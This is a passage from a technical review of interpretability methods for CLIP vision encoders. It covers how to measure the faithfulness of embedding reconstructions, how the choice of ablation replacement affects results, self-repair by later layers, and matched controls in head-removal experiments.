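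Dhimoïla and colleagues obtained these figures with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They trained them on a million image–caption pairs from LAION, a collection of web data, and allowed 20 entries per embedding. They then tested the reconstructions on ImageNet:

| Encoder | Explained variance on LAION | ImageNet accuracy, original | ImageNet accuracy, reconstructed |
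|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.837 | 60% | 35.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.787 | 73% | 47.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.742 | 63% | 40.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.747 | 72% | 50.4% |
| SigLIP | 0.784 | 73% | 46.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.885 | 75% | 44.8% |

Every encoder loses more than 20 points of accuracy, and SigLIP 2, with the highest explained variance, loses the most. The comparison is imperfect because the explained variance comes from LAION and the accuracy from ImageNet, and because the accuracy test reconstructs the class texts as well as the images. The reconstructions did better on LAION. For ViT-B/32, the share of images and captions matched to their partner among 256 candidates fell only from 97% to 88%. So some of the loss on ImageNet probably comes from applying a dictionary to data unlike its training data. The table is still a good reason not to infer accuracy from explained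 variance, especially across datasets.

### When an error changes a prediction

The link between the two kinds of measure is the margin, the lead of the winning class over its rivals. Suppose CLIP assigns an image to class $a$. The reconstruction still ranks $a$ above class $b$ if

$$\langle z,w_a-w_b\rangle+\langle\hat z-z,\,w_a-w_b\rangle>0.$$

The first term is the original lead and the second is the error's effect on it. An error perpendicular to $w_a-w_b$ does not affect this comparison, however long it is.

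When only the cosine $\rho$ between $z$ and $\hat z$ is known, one has to assume the worst direction. Since the length of $\hat z$ doesn't affect the prediction, we can rescale it to bring it as close to $z$ as possible, which leaves an error of length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ (for positive $\rho$). An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the prediction is certain to survive if

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}<\min_{b\neq a}\frac{\langle z,w_a-w_b\rangle}{\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert}.$$

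The right-hand side is the distance from $z$ to the nearest boundary between class $a$ and another class.

This guarantee requires a very high cosine. If two class texts have a cosine of 0.8, then $\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert\approx0.63$, and an image that leads by 0.02 is only 0.032 from the boundary, so the condition requires a cosine above 0.9995. Most errors shift the lead far less than the worst-case error does. At a cosine of 0.9 the error has length 0.44, but if it points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, it typically shifts the lead by only 0.01. The image would probably keep its class against this rival, but it could still lose to one of ImageNet's 998 other classes. Two reconstructions with the same cosine can therefore differ greatly in accuracy, depending on whether their errors lie along the differences between class texts.

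The same reasoning applies to removing part of an embedding. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove that the removal reverses the order of two classes exactly when the removed part and the remainder shift their score difference in opposite directions and the removed part shifts it more. Removing a part that adds the same amount to every class score therefore doesn't change the predictions. They tested something close to this case. Some entries in their dictionaries are active almost only for images or only for texts, and the strongest of these point in nearly the same direction and never occur together, so they act as a constant offset. Removing all the single-modality entries reduced the distance between the image and text means for ViT-B/32 from 0.86 to 0.11, which would be a large error as measured by raw cosine similarity. Yet the accuracy of the reconstruction only fell from 35.0% to 34.0%, and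 across the six encoders the change ranged from −1.0 to +2.0 points.

### A task with few classes tests few directions

The margin condition also explains why accuracy can overstate the quality of a reconstruction. Predictions depend on an embedding only through its inner products with differences between class texts, and $K$ classes have at most $K-1$ independent differences. A two-class task therefore tests only one direction, so a reconstruction of a 768-dimensional embedding could be wrong in the other 767 without changing any prediction. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow up to 999 independent differences, which is enough to cover the whole space, although they may cover some directions only weakly.

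Zhao and colleagues partly illustrate this. They rebuilt the 512-dimensional embeddings of ViT-B/32 from 50 concepts and measured zero-shot accuracy on three datasets. On Waterbirds, which has two classes, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.5%. On iWildCam, where the task is to identify species in wildlife-camera photographs, it fell from 6.23% to 3.83%, a loss of almost two fifths. This is weak evidence because CLIP's accuracy on iWildCam was already very low. Accuracy can also fall on two-class tasks, as it did on CelebA, a set of portraits usually split into two classes by hair colour, where the average dropped from 81.2% to 78.1%.

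Their main experiment shows a different weakness of accuracy, which is that it counts a corrected mistake as an improvement when a test of faithfulness should count it as a deviation. After they removed concepts they had identified as spurious, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, accuracy rose to 89.6% on Waterbirds and 18.8% on iWildCam, well above the original model. The resulting embeddings are better for classification, but they are worse reconstructions of CLIP than the ones with all 50 concepts because they no longer reproduce CLIP's mistakes.

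### Equal accuracy does not mean equal predictions

Gandelsman and colleagues measured 75.25% accuracy on ImageNet for the full ViT-L/14 and 72.77% after replacing head outputs with text descriptions. The 2.48-point drop is the share of images that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right, so predictions may have changed on many more than 2.48% of the images.

To find the limits, let $a$ and $b$ be the two accuracies and $x$ the share of images that both versions classify correctly. The share that changes between right and wrong is $a+b-2x$. The overlap $x$ can't exceed the smaller accuracy, and it can't be less than $a+b-1$ (or 0, if that is negative). Hence

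$$|a-b|\;\le\;\text{share changing between right and wrong}\;\le\;\min(a+b,\;2-a-b).$$

For accuracies of 75.25% and 72.77%, the limits are 2.48% and 51.98%. Agreement is slightly different, because two wrong predictions may or may not be the same class. It lies between $\max(0,a+b-1)$ and $1-|a-b|$, which in this example are 48.02% and 97.52%. The exact value depends on the individual predictions, which an experimenter has already computed to obtain the accuracies.

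The upper limits describe an extreme case, but large disagreements do occur. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, report both measures for three methods that rebuild an embedding from concepts. The oldest, SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings, 2024), looks for a few vocabulary words whose text embeddings add up to the image embedding. For each image it chooses weights $u$ on a matrix $C$ of word embeddings by minimising

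$$\lVert z-u^{\top}C\rVert_2^2+\lVert u\rVert_1,$$

up to a factor that sets the strength of the second term. That term pushes most of the weights to zero. EXPLAIN-R (2025) takes its concepts from captions written by a separate model, BLIP-2, and learns to turn them into a substitute embedding. GRACE, the method that Peirone and colleagues propose, starts from CLIP's own similarities between the image and about 18,000 concepts. It trains the rebuilt embeddings to have the same pairwise cosines as the originals, and to lie closer to their own original than to the others.

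Their results on ImageNet, all with ViT-B/32, include a variant of EXPLAIN-R that takes its concepts from CLIP's similarities instead of captions:

| Embedding | Accuracy | Agreement with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.92% | 100% |
| SpLiCE | 42.91% | 51.33% |
| EXPLAIN-R, concepts from captions | 50.77% | 50.19% |
| EXPLAIN-R, concepts from CLIP | 52.51% | 67.72% |
| GRACE | 48.04% | 60.15% |

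The caption-based EXPLAIN-R is almost 8 points more accurate than SpLiCE but agrees with CLIP slightly less. Its predictions match the correct labels slightly more often than they match CLIP's predictions, which is odd for a method meant to stand in for CLIP. This is probably because the captions contain information from BLIP-2. Replacing them with CLIP's own similarities raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but agreement by 17.5. In Peirone and colleagues' ImageNet results, EXPLAIN-R is more accurate than GRACE, although they write that GRACE beats both earlier methods on accuracy and agreement.

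Image retrieval gives a more extreme case. On the COCO dataset, CLIP ranks the correct image first for 47.48% of captions, and the caption-based EXPLAIN-R does so for 47.42%. But the two rank the same image first for only 39.68% of captions, so their similar accuracy doesn't show that EXPLAIN-R reproduces CLIP's predictions.

All these methods lose a good deal, and explanations differ. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to the fixed vocabulary. They prove a lower bound on SpLiCE's error that grows with the distance between the true concepts and the nearest combinations of vocabulary words. However, a vocabulary of thousands of words normally spans all 512 or 768 dimensions, in which case some combination of words equals any given vector and the bound is zero. SpLiCE's preference for few words is therefore the more likely cause. Peirone and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the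 modality gap, because sums of text embeddings have to reach a region that contains only image embeddings. The two causes may work together, since bridging the gap takes some of the few words available.

Agreement also has weaknesses. It counts a change between two breeds of terrier as heavily as a change from a terrier to a bridge, and it counts an image that was nearly tied between two classes as heavily as one classified with high confidence. Like accuracy, it depends on the number of classes.

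### Divergence between the class distributions

The last measure in the table, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two full sets of class probabilities and is zero only if they are identical. Unlike agreement, it detects a fall in the top class's probability that leaves it ranked first, and a change in the order of the lower-ranked classes. It does not detect an error that adds the same amount to every class score.

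A small enough divergence also guarantees an unchanged prediction. Let $g$ be the difference between the two highest probabilities in the original distribution. For the reconstruction to change the top class, it must close this gap, so the absolute differences between the two distributions must sum to at least $g$ over all classes. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the divergence in natural-log units. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever $D<g^2/2$. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a divergence below 0.08 is enough.

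The divergence depends heavily on the temperature $\tau$. With $\tau=0.01$, about the value in the released CLIP models, a class whose cosine similarity is 0.02 higher than another's is 7.4 times as probable. With $\tau=0.1$ it is only 1.2 times as probable, and the same reconstruction would have a far smaller divergence. Divergences are comparable only at the same temperature and with the same class texts. The divergence for a single image has no upper limit, so a few images whose confident predictions change class can dominate the average, and the median is worth reporting too.

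An experiment by Peirone and colleagues shows that agreement depends on the texts. They trained a version of GRACE with an additional penalty, the KL divergence between the original and rebuilt similarities of images to captions. Agreement on the first choice rose from 55.24% to 62.72% when the task was to find the caption for a Flickr30k image. The penalty made little difference when the texts were class names. Agreement rose from 60.15% to 60.68% on ImageNet and fell from 41.78% to 41.18% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers.

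### A good total does not validate the parts

All six measures compare whole embeddings, so they can miss errors in the parts, as can the numerical check on the exact sum. One example is CompAlign, which Balasubramanian and colleagues used to map DeiT's components into CLIP's space. Using separate maps for the components instead of a shared one raised the cosine between the total and CLIP's embedding only from 0.77 to 0.83, but more than doubled the score for matches between component descriptions, from 0.08 to 0.185.

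Dhimoïla and colleagues demonstrate the problem on artificial embeddings that they built from known concepts. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and one with a penalty that encourages matching images and texts to use the same entries. Both explained at least 99% of the variance. On data whose concepts were common to images and texts, the similarity between learned and true concept activations averaged 0.29 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.52 for the one with the penalty. On data without this property, the two did about equally well (0.83 and 0.81).

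Improving the reconstruction can make the concept weights worse. Peirone and colleagues tried four ways of mapping concept texts towards the visual embeddings in a video version of GRACE, and compared the resulting concept weights with human judgements of how similar two videos are. With no map, agreement with the original model was 67.08% and the rank correlation with the human judgements was 0.539. A small neural network raised agreement to 80.37% but lowered the correlation to 0.479, the worst of the four. They chose a rotation, which reached 77.86% and 0.510.

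## Choose what replaces a removed component, and what to compare it with

Removing a component from CLIP's sum means replacing it with another vector, such as the zero vector. The choice of vector can change the result even when the sum has only three terms.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an image's embedding is (1.0, 0.5), the sum of the contributions (0.6, 0.2), (0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.4). Class A has the text embedding (1, 0) and class B has (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. The image scores 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, so the prediction is B. The table shows the effect of replacing the third contribution with different vectors.

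| Replacement | Reconstruction | Cosine with the original | Score for A | Score for B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.0, 0.5) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | B |
| Zero, (0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.78 | A |
| Dataset mean, (0.1, 0.3) | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.997 | 1.00 | 1.04 | B |
| Another image's value, (0.1, 0.1) | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 | A |
| Another image's value, (0.1, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.997 | 1.00 | 1.16 | B |

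The first two contributions together favour A by 0.12, and the third favours B by 0.22, so the prediction is B. Zero ablation removes the third contribution, which changes the prediction to A. Replacing the third contribution with its dataset mean keeps the prediction at B, because the mean favours B by 0.16.

Mean ablation therefore removes what a component contributes for this particular image and keeps what it adds to every image. Experimenters usually want this, but the mean still adds 0.16 in favour of B to every image. If the prediction doesn't change, that shows only that the remaining components plus this constant are enough to produce it.

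### What each replacement assumes

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common methods for replacing a component's value. Zero ablation and mean ablation insert a constant, and resample ablation inserts the component's value on another, randomly chosen input, so none of these replacements carries information about the current input. Counterfactual ablation takes the value from a related input that differs only in the respect under study, so some information about the current input remains.

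Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. They imagine a classifier with two inputs and two classes that relies on a single component. After pure deletion, it should give each class a probability of 0.5. If the component's value instead comes from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong class. An experimenter measuring a component's importance wants the effect of deletion, so spoofing inflates the estimate.

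For CLIP's direct contributions, we can calculate the cost of each replacement. Let $c$ be the sum of the removed contributions for an image, $\bar c$ its average over the dataset and $V$ the average of $\lVert c-\bar c\rVert^2$. A constant replacement $a$ has the average squared error

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert a-c_i\rVert^2=V+\lVert a-\bar c\rVert^2.$$

| Replacement | Average squared error of the embedding | Assumption |
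|---|---|---|
| Zero | $V+\lVert\bar c\rVert^2$ | The component's average is part of what the test should remove |
| Dataset mean | $V$ | The average is a neutral value |
| Value from a random other image | $2V$ | False information does no more harm than missing information |
| Fitted constant | At least $V$ | A constant chosen to help the other components is a fair stand-in for absence |

Resampling doubles the error because it removes the original image's deviation from the mean and adds another image's deviation. The error is $2V$ when all removed components take their values from the same other image. If each takes its value from a different image, the second $V$ becomes the sum of the components' separate variances, which can be larger or smaller than $V$.

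Li and Janson point out that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared distance and the output is linear in the component. Once the final normalisation is frozen, direct contributions meet the second condition exactly, because the embedding is their sum. But the constant that minimises squared error may not preserve the most predictions. Their method, optimal ablation, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's outputs as close as possible to the original's. Under the same loss, no replacement that ignores the input can do better on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and none of them does better.

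In CLIP's sum, the constants for all the removed components add up to a single vector, so ViT-L/14 would need only 768 fitted numbers. These should be fitted on images that the test doesn't use. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for finding the parts of a language model that perform a task, fits its constants on a training split and stops when the loss, the model's error on the task, no longer improves on a validation split. Li and Janson's distance from the original outputs is the better loss for testing faithfulness, because a constant fitted to correct labels could fix CLIP's mistakes.

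The choice of replacement can greatly change how important a component appears. Li and Janson compared replacements on GPT-2 Small, ablating one attention head or MLP at a time while the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss under the optimal constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under the mean, so most of the apparent importance under those three methods came from the replacement. These figures include the reactions of later layers, which a sum of direct contributions leaves out, so CLIP's direct contributions may behave quite differently.

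The usual objection to zero ablation also concerns later layers. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later ones inputs unlike any they normally receive, whereas the mean keeps the information that all inputs share. In the paper's experiments, maintaining performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. When one edits only CLIP's final sum, no later component receives the change, but zero ablation still has the extra term $\lVert\bar c\rVert^2$ and shifts the scores of all images in the same direction, which can favour some classes over others.

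### Which images supply the mean

Gandelsman and colleagues computed their means on the ImageNet validation set, the same 50,000 images on which they measured accuracy. The replacement therefore contains information from the test images, but the effect on squared error is tiny. The expected squared error is $(1-1/n)$ times the true variance if the mean comes from the $n$ test images, and $(1+1/n)$ times if it comes from $n$ other images of the same kind. For 50,000 images, the two differ by 0.004%.

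For a group of 20 images they differ by about 10%, so small groups need a separate source. Li and Janson's language data included an extreme case. Only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the "mean" there was that prompt's own value. Averaging within each class is even worse, because the replacement then reveals the correct label.

The make-up of the dataset matters more than the overlap. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a useful way to see this. They take pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and place every replacement on a single scale. If a component has the value $a$ on an input and $a'$ on its partner, the dose of a replacement $v$ is

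$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two inputs, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Consider a CLIP head that responds to backgrounds, and suppose its output along some direction is 3 for a bird on land and 1 for the same bird on water. (The numbers are invented.)

| Replacement | Value | Dose for the land image | Dose for the water image |
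|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, half the images on land | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, three quarters on land | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |

All three replacements remove the difference between the two images, but they leave different offsets, which can change predictions. Only the balanced mean is neutral between land and water. The unbalanced mean makes every background look somewhat like land, and zero makes every background look more like water than the original water image does.

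The same problem could arise in the study of demographic bias by Yasser and colleagues, who averaged each head's output over their whole evaluation set of 25,416 photographs. If most people in a dataset are men, the mean output of a gender head will be closer to its typical value for men, and mean ablation will assign that mean to every photograph. Averaging the output separately for men and women and then taking the midpoint would avoid this. Reporting results with means from two datasets would show how much the results depend on the choice of dataset.

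### Editing the sum or rerunning the network

An experimenter can replace a head's contribution in two places. The first method stores all the contributions from a normal run, changes one term of the final sum and adds up the terms again. The second inserts the replacement while the network is running and lets every later block compute its output from the altered stream. If $r$ replaces component $k$, and $c_j'$ is what component $j$ contributes in the altered run, then with frozen normalisation

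$$M_{\text{direct}}=M-c_k+r,\qquad M_{\text{forward}}=M_{\text{direct}}+\sum_{j\text{ after }k}(c_j'-c_j).$$

The last sum is the later layers' reaction. It includes both the loss of useful information they would have read from the head and any compensation for it.

The difference between the two methods depends on the head's layer. In ViT-L/14, a head in the last layer can influence only the MLP that follows it, while a head in layer 20 can influence the MLPs of four layers and the attention blocks of three. The forward method also requires deciding what to do at the patch positions, because a head adds its output there as well as at the class token, and later heads use that output. Ablating the whole head requires a replacement at each position.

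Gandelsman et al. and Yasser et al. edit only direct contributions. This is the right way to test whether a group of terms reproduces the embedding, but it doesn't test how CLIP would perform without the head.

When a component is removed from a language model, later layers often offset part of the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer made another compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would be an obvious reason to learn backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the neurons of the final MLP after removing a single head. Roughly 60% of them barely reacted, and the changes in the others were spread widely. In one case, the 1,000 neurons that reacted most accounted for only about half of the total change.

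Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons do not switch on in response to the damage. In their view, the neurons oppose the ablated component all the time, and this opposition weakens when the component's signal does. They tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they varied the dose of the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, and measured the contribution $E$ of a later unit to that verdict. Their model is a straight line,

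$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the dose and a negative $\gamma$ means that the unit opposes the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The researchers had selected units linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the high share of opposing units may not be typical.

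If later layers behave like this in CLIP, the amount of apparent compensation will depend on the replacement. Replacing a component with zero, if that amounts to a dose of −2, would produce more opposition from later layers than replacing it with the mean, at a dose of 0. Ahmad and colleagues found that the linear relationship held only for doses between −1 and 1, so results from one replacement could not simply be scaled to predict those from another.

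All three studies concern language models, so CLIP may or may not compensate. Its image encoder has the same residual structure but a different training objective, and it produces an embedding instead of a next word. To test for compensation, one can measure how much the ablation changes the predicted class's lead over its closest rival for each image, first with the direct edit to the sum and then with the forward edit to the run. If the direct edit reduces the lead by 0.020 and the forward edit by 0.012, the later layers have offset 40% of the direct loss. If the forward edit instead reduces it by 0.030, the later layers depended on the head's output, and the direct edit understated the head's importance.

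### Random heads and the Waterbirds experiment

Removing any part of a network can change accuracy, so the effect of removing chosen heads needs to be compared with that of removing other heads. For their Waterbirds experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues used the best of five random sets of ten heads as the comparison. In ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 57.7% after removing the random set and 72.9% after removing the location heads. The difference was smaller in ViT-B/16 (52.3% and 57.5%).

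Taking the best of five random sets is cautious because it makes the control harder to beat, but it hides the typical effect of removing ten random heads. The average of the five could be below the original 47.7%, or it could be well above it, which would suggest that removing almost any heads helps. Reporting the average and range would show which is the case.

Worst-group accuracy also hides much of what happened. Here are the accuracies in percent for all four combinations of bird and background, before and after the removal of the location heads:

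| Model | Water bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on water | Land bird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

If the heads carry background information, removing them should improve accuracy for birds on misleading backgrounds, but improve it little, or even lower it, for birds on matching ones. This happened in all three models. The gap in average accuracy between matching and misleading backgrounds fell from about 37 to 18 points in the two smaller models, and from 29 to 15 in ViT-H/14. By this measure, removing the heads worked about equally well in all three, although worst-group accuracy in ViT-H/14 rose by only 6 points. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report accuracy by background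 for the random heads, so we don't know how much of the narrowing is specific to location heads.

In 2026, *From Weights to Concepts* repeated the removal with zero ablation, which, unlike mean ablation, requires no images. Worst-group accuracy in ViT-L/14 rose from 47.9% to 68.0%, and overall accuracy from 73.5% to 81.8%. The original experiment had raised overall accuracy from 73.1% to 84.2%. Zero ablation might be expected to improve overall accuracy less if it also shifts the class scores, but the two experiments may differ in more than the replacement. Their baselines differ slightly, and the paper describes the re-run only as zero ablation of the heads, which could mean either kind of edit. The original paper's main text describes mean ablation, but an appendix caption refers to "zeroing the direct effects". Running both replacements in the same code, with the same heads and images,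 would show how much the choice of replacement affects accuracy.

Waterbirds would also allow a more precise test, a counterfactual ablation. One could paste the same bird onto two different backgrounds, then replace the location heads' contributions for one image with those from the other. If these heads carry only the background cue, the swap should move the prediction towards the class that the new background suggests and leave information about the bird intact.

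### Matching the control to the chosen heads

Random heads are a fair control only if removing them could have had a similar effect to removing the chosen heads. Gandelsman and colleagues found that nearly all direct effects come from the last four layers of the network. In ViT-L/14, these layers contain 64 of the 384 heads, so ten heads drawn at random from the whole network would include fewer than two of them on average, and removing the rest would do almost nothing. The paper does not specify which layers its random heads came from or how many location heads were removed, so the two sets may differ in both layer and size.

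Yasser and colleagues' four gender heads in ViT-L/14 included two from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23, and they drew each random set from the same layers in the same numbers. They used ten random sets and reported means and standard deviations. A lower Cramér's V means less bias.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 (gender) |
| Four gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 (gender) |
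| Four matched random heads | 64.16 ± 0.27% | 0.381 ± 0.002 (gender) |
| None | 64.30% | 0.224 (age) |
| Three age heads | 64.50% | 0.222 (age) |
| Three matched random heads | 63.87 ± 0.45% | 0.226 ± 0.001 (age) |

The reduction in gender bias is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random sets, so the layers and the number of heads do not explain it. The chosen age heads differ from the random ones by about four standard deviations, but only because the random sets vary so little. The change in age bias is too small to matter in practice, so the size of an effect has to be judged separately from its distance to the control.

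Matching does not remove the advantage that the chosen heads gain from tuning the selection thresholds. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds and kept the one with the lowest gender bias that did not reduce accuracy. Because this rule excluded any set that lowered accuracy, the small gain in accuracy is weak evidence for any conclusion. Choosing the heads on half the photographs and measuring the effect on the other half would remove the advantage from tuning.

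A control for the whole set can also miss that one head accounts for most of the effect. Removing only head 4 of layer 23 lowered Cramér's V for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237, and removing all four gender heads lowered it to 0.212. For craftsmen, the same head accounted for about 90% of the reduction. The natural comparison for a single head is with the other 15 in its layer, and one can test all of them instead of drawing at random. Head 4 of layer 23 also carries more than a gender signal, since it was among the three heads that the researchers selected for age, and removing it raised the age bias for guards from 0.238 to 0.252.

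Removing equal numbers of heads does not guarantee removing equal amounts of information, because two heads in the same layer can differ greatly in how much their outputs vary between images. Mean-ablating a head with nearly constant output changes almost nothing, so it is a weak control. The same problem can arise with directions within heads. *From Weights to Concepts* deleted selected directions and, as a control, an equal number of random ones. The random deletions reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 45.1% on average over five runs, but the random directions may have been weaker than the selected ones. Nor is this a control for removing whole heads, so the 45.1% should not be compared with the 68.0% above. A stricter comparison uses random sets whose summed contributions have about the same variance $V$ as the set under test. Mean ablation then causes about the same average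 squared error in the embedding for both, and any remaining difference in the predictions comes from the direction of the error.

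## Test whether the late attention heads are enough

Gandelsman and colleagues claim that the attention heads in CLIP's last four layers are enough to classify images. The test is to replace every other direct contribution with its average and classify the images again.

### Averaging the MLPs and the early attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues used three models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. All three were trained on LAION-2B, a collection of image–text pairs. They took the averages and measured zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet validation set.

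| Direct contributions replaced by their averages | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.22% | 75.25% | 77.95% |
| All MLPs | 67.04% | 74.12% | 76.30% |
| What the heads read at the class token's own position | 69.37% | 74.38% | 76.89% |
| Both | 67.32% | 73.87% | 76.29% |

Replacing the contributions of all 24 MLPs in ViT-L/14 with their averages lowers accuracy by about one point. The smallest model depends more on its MLPs, but its accuracy still falls by only 3.18 points.

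Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the first attention layer, then the first two, and so on towards the output. Accuracy barely changed until only the last four layers were left, and it fell steeply once they averaged those as well. Those four layers hold a third of the 144 heads in ViT-B/16, a sixth of the 384 in ViT-L/14 and an eighth of the 512 in ViT-H/14, so the claim that the late heads are enough is strongest for the largest model.

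These two experiments do not quite establish the claim, because they averaged the MLPs and the early attention layers separately, and testing the claim requires averaging both at once. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged both in their experiment with text descriptions, which also simplified the outputs of the late heads, and ViT-L/14 still reached 72.77%. The late heads with their full outputs would probably do at least as well, so the combined loss would be 2.5 points or less. A direct measurement could use the same stored contributions, without running the model again.

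All these results are accuracies on one dataset, so agreement with the original model remains to be measured.

### Why the losses do not add up

ViT-B/16 loses 3.18 points from averaging the MLPs and 0.85 from averaging the class token's position, but only 2.90 from averaging both. The joint loss is also smaller than the sum of the separate losses in the other two models, ViT-L/14 (1.38 against 2.00 points) and ViT-H/14 (1.66 against 2.71).

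Part of the reason is overlap, since an image misclassified under each replacement alone counts only once when both are made. But overlap can't explain why ViT-B/16 is 0.28 points more accurate with both replaced than with only the MLPs replaced. That is a net gain of 140 of the 50,000 images, so some images must be misclassified with only the MLPs replaced but classified correctly with both replaced.

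The changes in the embedding itself do add up exactly, as long as the normalisation stays frozen. If the correct class leads a rival by $m$, and the two replacements change this lead by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the lead after both is

$$m+\delta_1+\delta_2.$$

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label's lead is positive. Suppose the correct label, "cat", leads "dog" by 0.010. Replacing the MLPs' contributions with their averages changes the lead by −0.012, and doing the same for the class token's position changes it by +0.004. The first replacement alone makes the prediction wrong, but both together leave "cat" ahead by 0.002.

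The opposite can also happen. If each of two replacements lowers the lead by 0.006, neither changes the prediction alone, but the two together do. Replacing many components together may therefore have a large effect even if replacing each one alone has almost none. To show that the late heads are enough, one has to replace everything else at once.

### Removing layers from the output backwards

Even if the late layers are enough, the early ones might be enough too. For example, two encoders might have three layers each. In one, every layer adds 0.01 to the lead of the correct class. In the other, the last layer adds 0.03 and the first two add nothing. Averaging the first two layers leaves both encoders with the right answer. Averaging only the last layer distinguishes them, because the first encoder keeps a lead of 0.02 and the second has none. The first encoder is redundant, meaning that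 several separate parts of its sum could each support the same prediction.

Balasubramanian and colleagues removed layers from last to first in six encoders, replacing each layer's attention and MLP contributions with their dataset averages, and measured ImageNet accuracy after each step. In CLIP (a ViT-B/16) and DINOv2, accuracy dropped quickly to zero after they removed the last few layers. DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT declined gradually and reached zero only after losing more than half their layers. MaxViT lost very little accuracy without its last four layers. In all six encoders, the first few layers contributed little directly.

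The four encoders that declined slowly were all trained on ImageNet, while CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on other, larger datasets. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer that training on ImageNet leads a model to encode features useful for this task redundantly across layers. Class labels don't seem to be the cause, since DINO learned without them and still declined slowly. But every model was tested on ImageNet, so the redundancy could be general or limited to images like those the model was trained on. Repeating the removal on a different dataset would help distinguish these possibilities. The architectures also differ, and MaxViT has many more layers than the others.

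Together, the two orders of removal show that in CLIP, the late layers' contributions are nearly enough and the early layers' contributions can't replace them. The early layers may still hold information about the class, because the test detects only information that lies along the differences between the class texts after the final projection. An early layer may encode a dog in other directions, which later layers then convert into ones the test can detect.

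The four-layer cut should not be reused for other encoders. Balasubramanian and colleagues kept 65 components separate for the plain vision transformers they analysed in detail, but 134 for Swin and 156 for MaxViT, because the useful contributions were spread over more layers. For a new model, one would plot accuracy and agreement for every possible cut, in both directions, and use the curves to choose the group.

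### When a subset beats the whole model

Some experiments have found that CLIP performs better without certain heads. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP in turn and measured how well the model found the image that matched a caption. Their score, mean recall, averages the share of captions whose image ranks first, in the top five and in the top ten. The full model scored 79.9%. With head 6 of the last layer suppressed, it scored 81.1%.

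The best of 144 trials will look good partly by luck. When Lin and colleagues suppressed all the heads that had seemed harmful individually, mean recall rose by 2.6 points on the images used to choose the heads and by 1.5 points on a separate test set. Some of the gain came from the selection, but more than half carried over to new images.

They then searched for the best combination of heads to keep, which typically excluded 30% to 40% of them. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of an English ViT-L/14 from 72.62% to 74.11%. On the retrieval benchmark ReCoS, their smallest English model improved from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural photographs but fell from 27.7% to 20.3% on images of computer code. The search had used mainly everyday photographs, so it did not favor keeping heads that matter for code.

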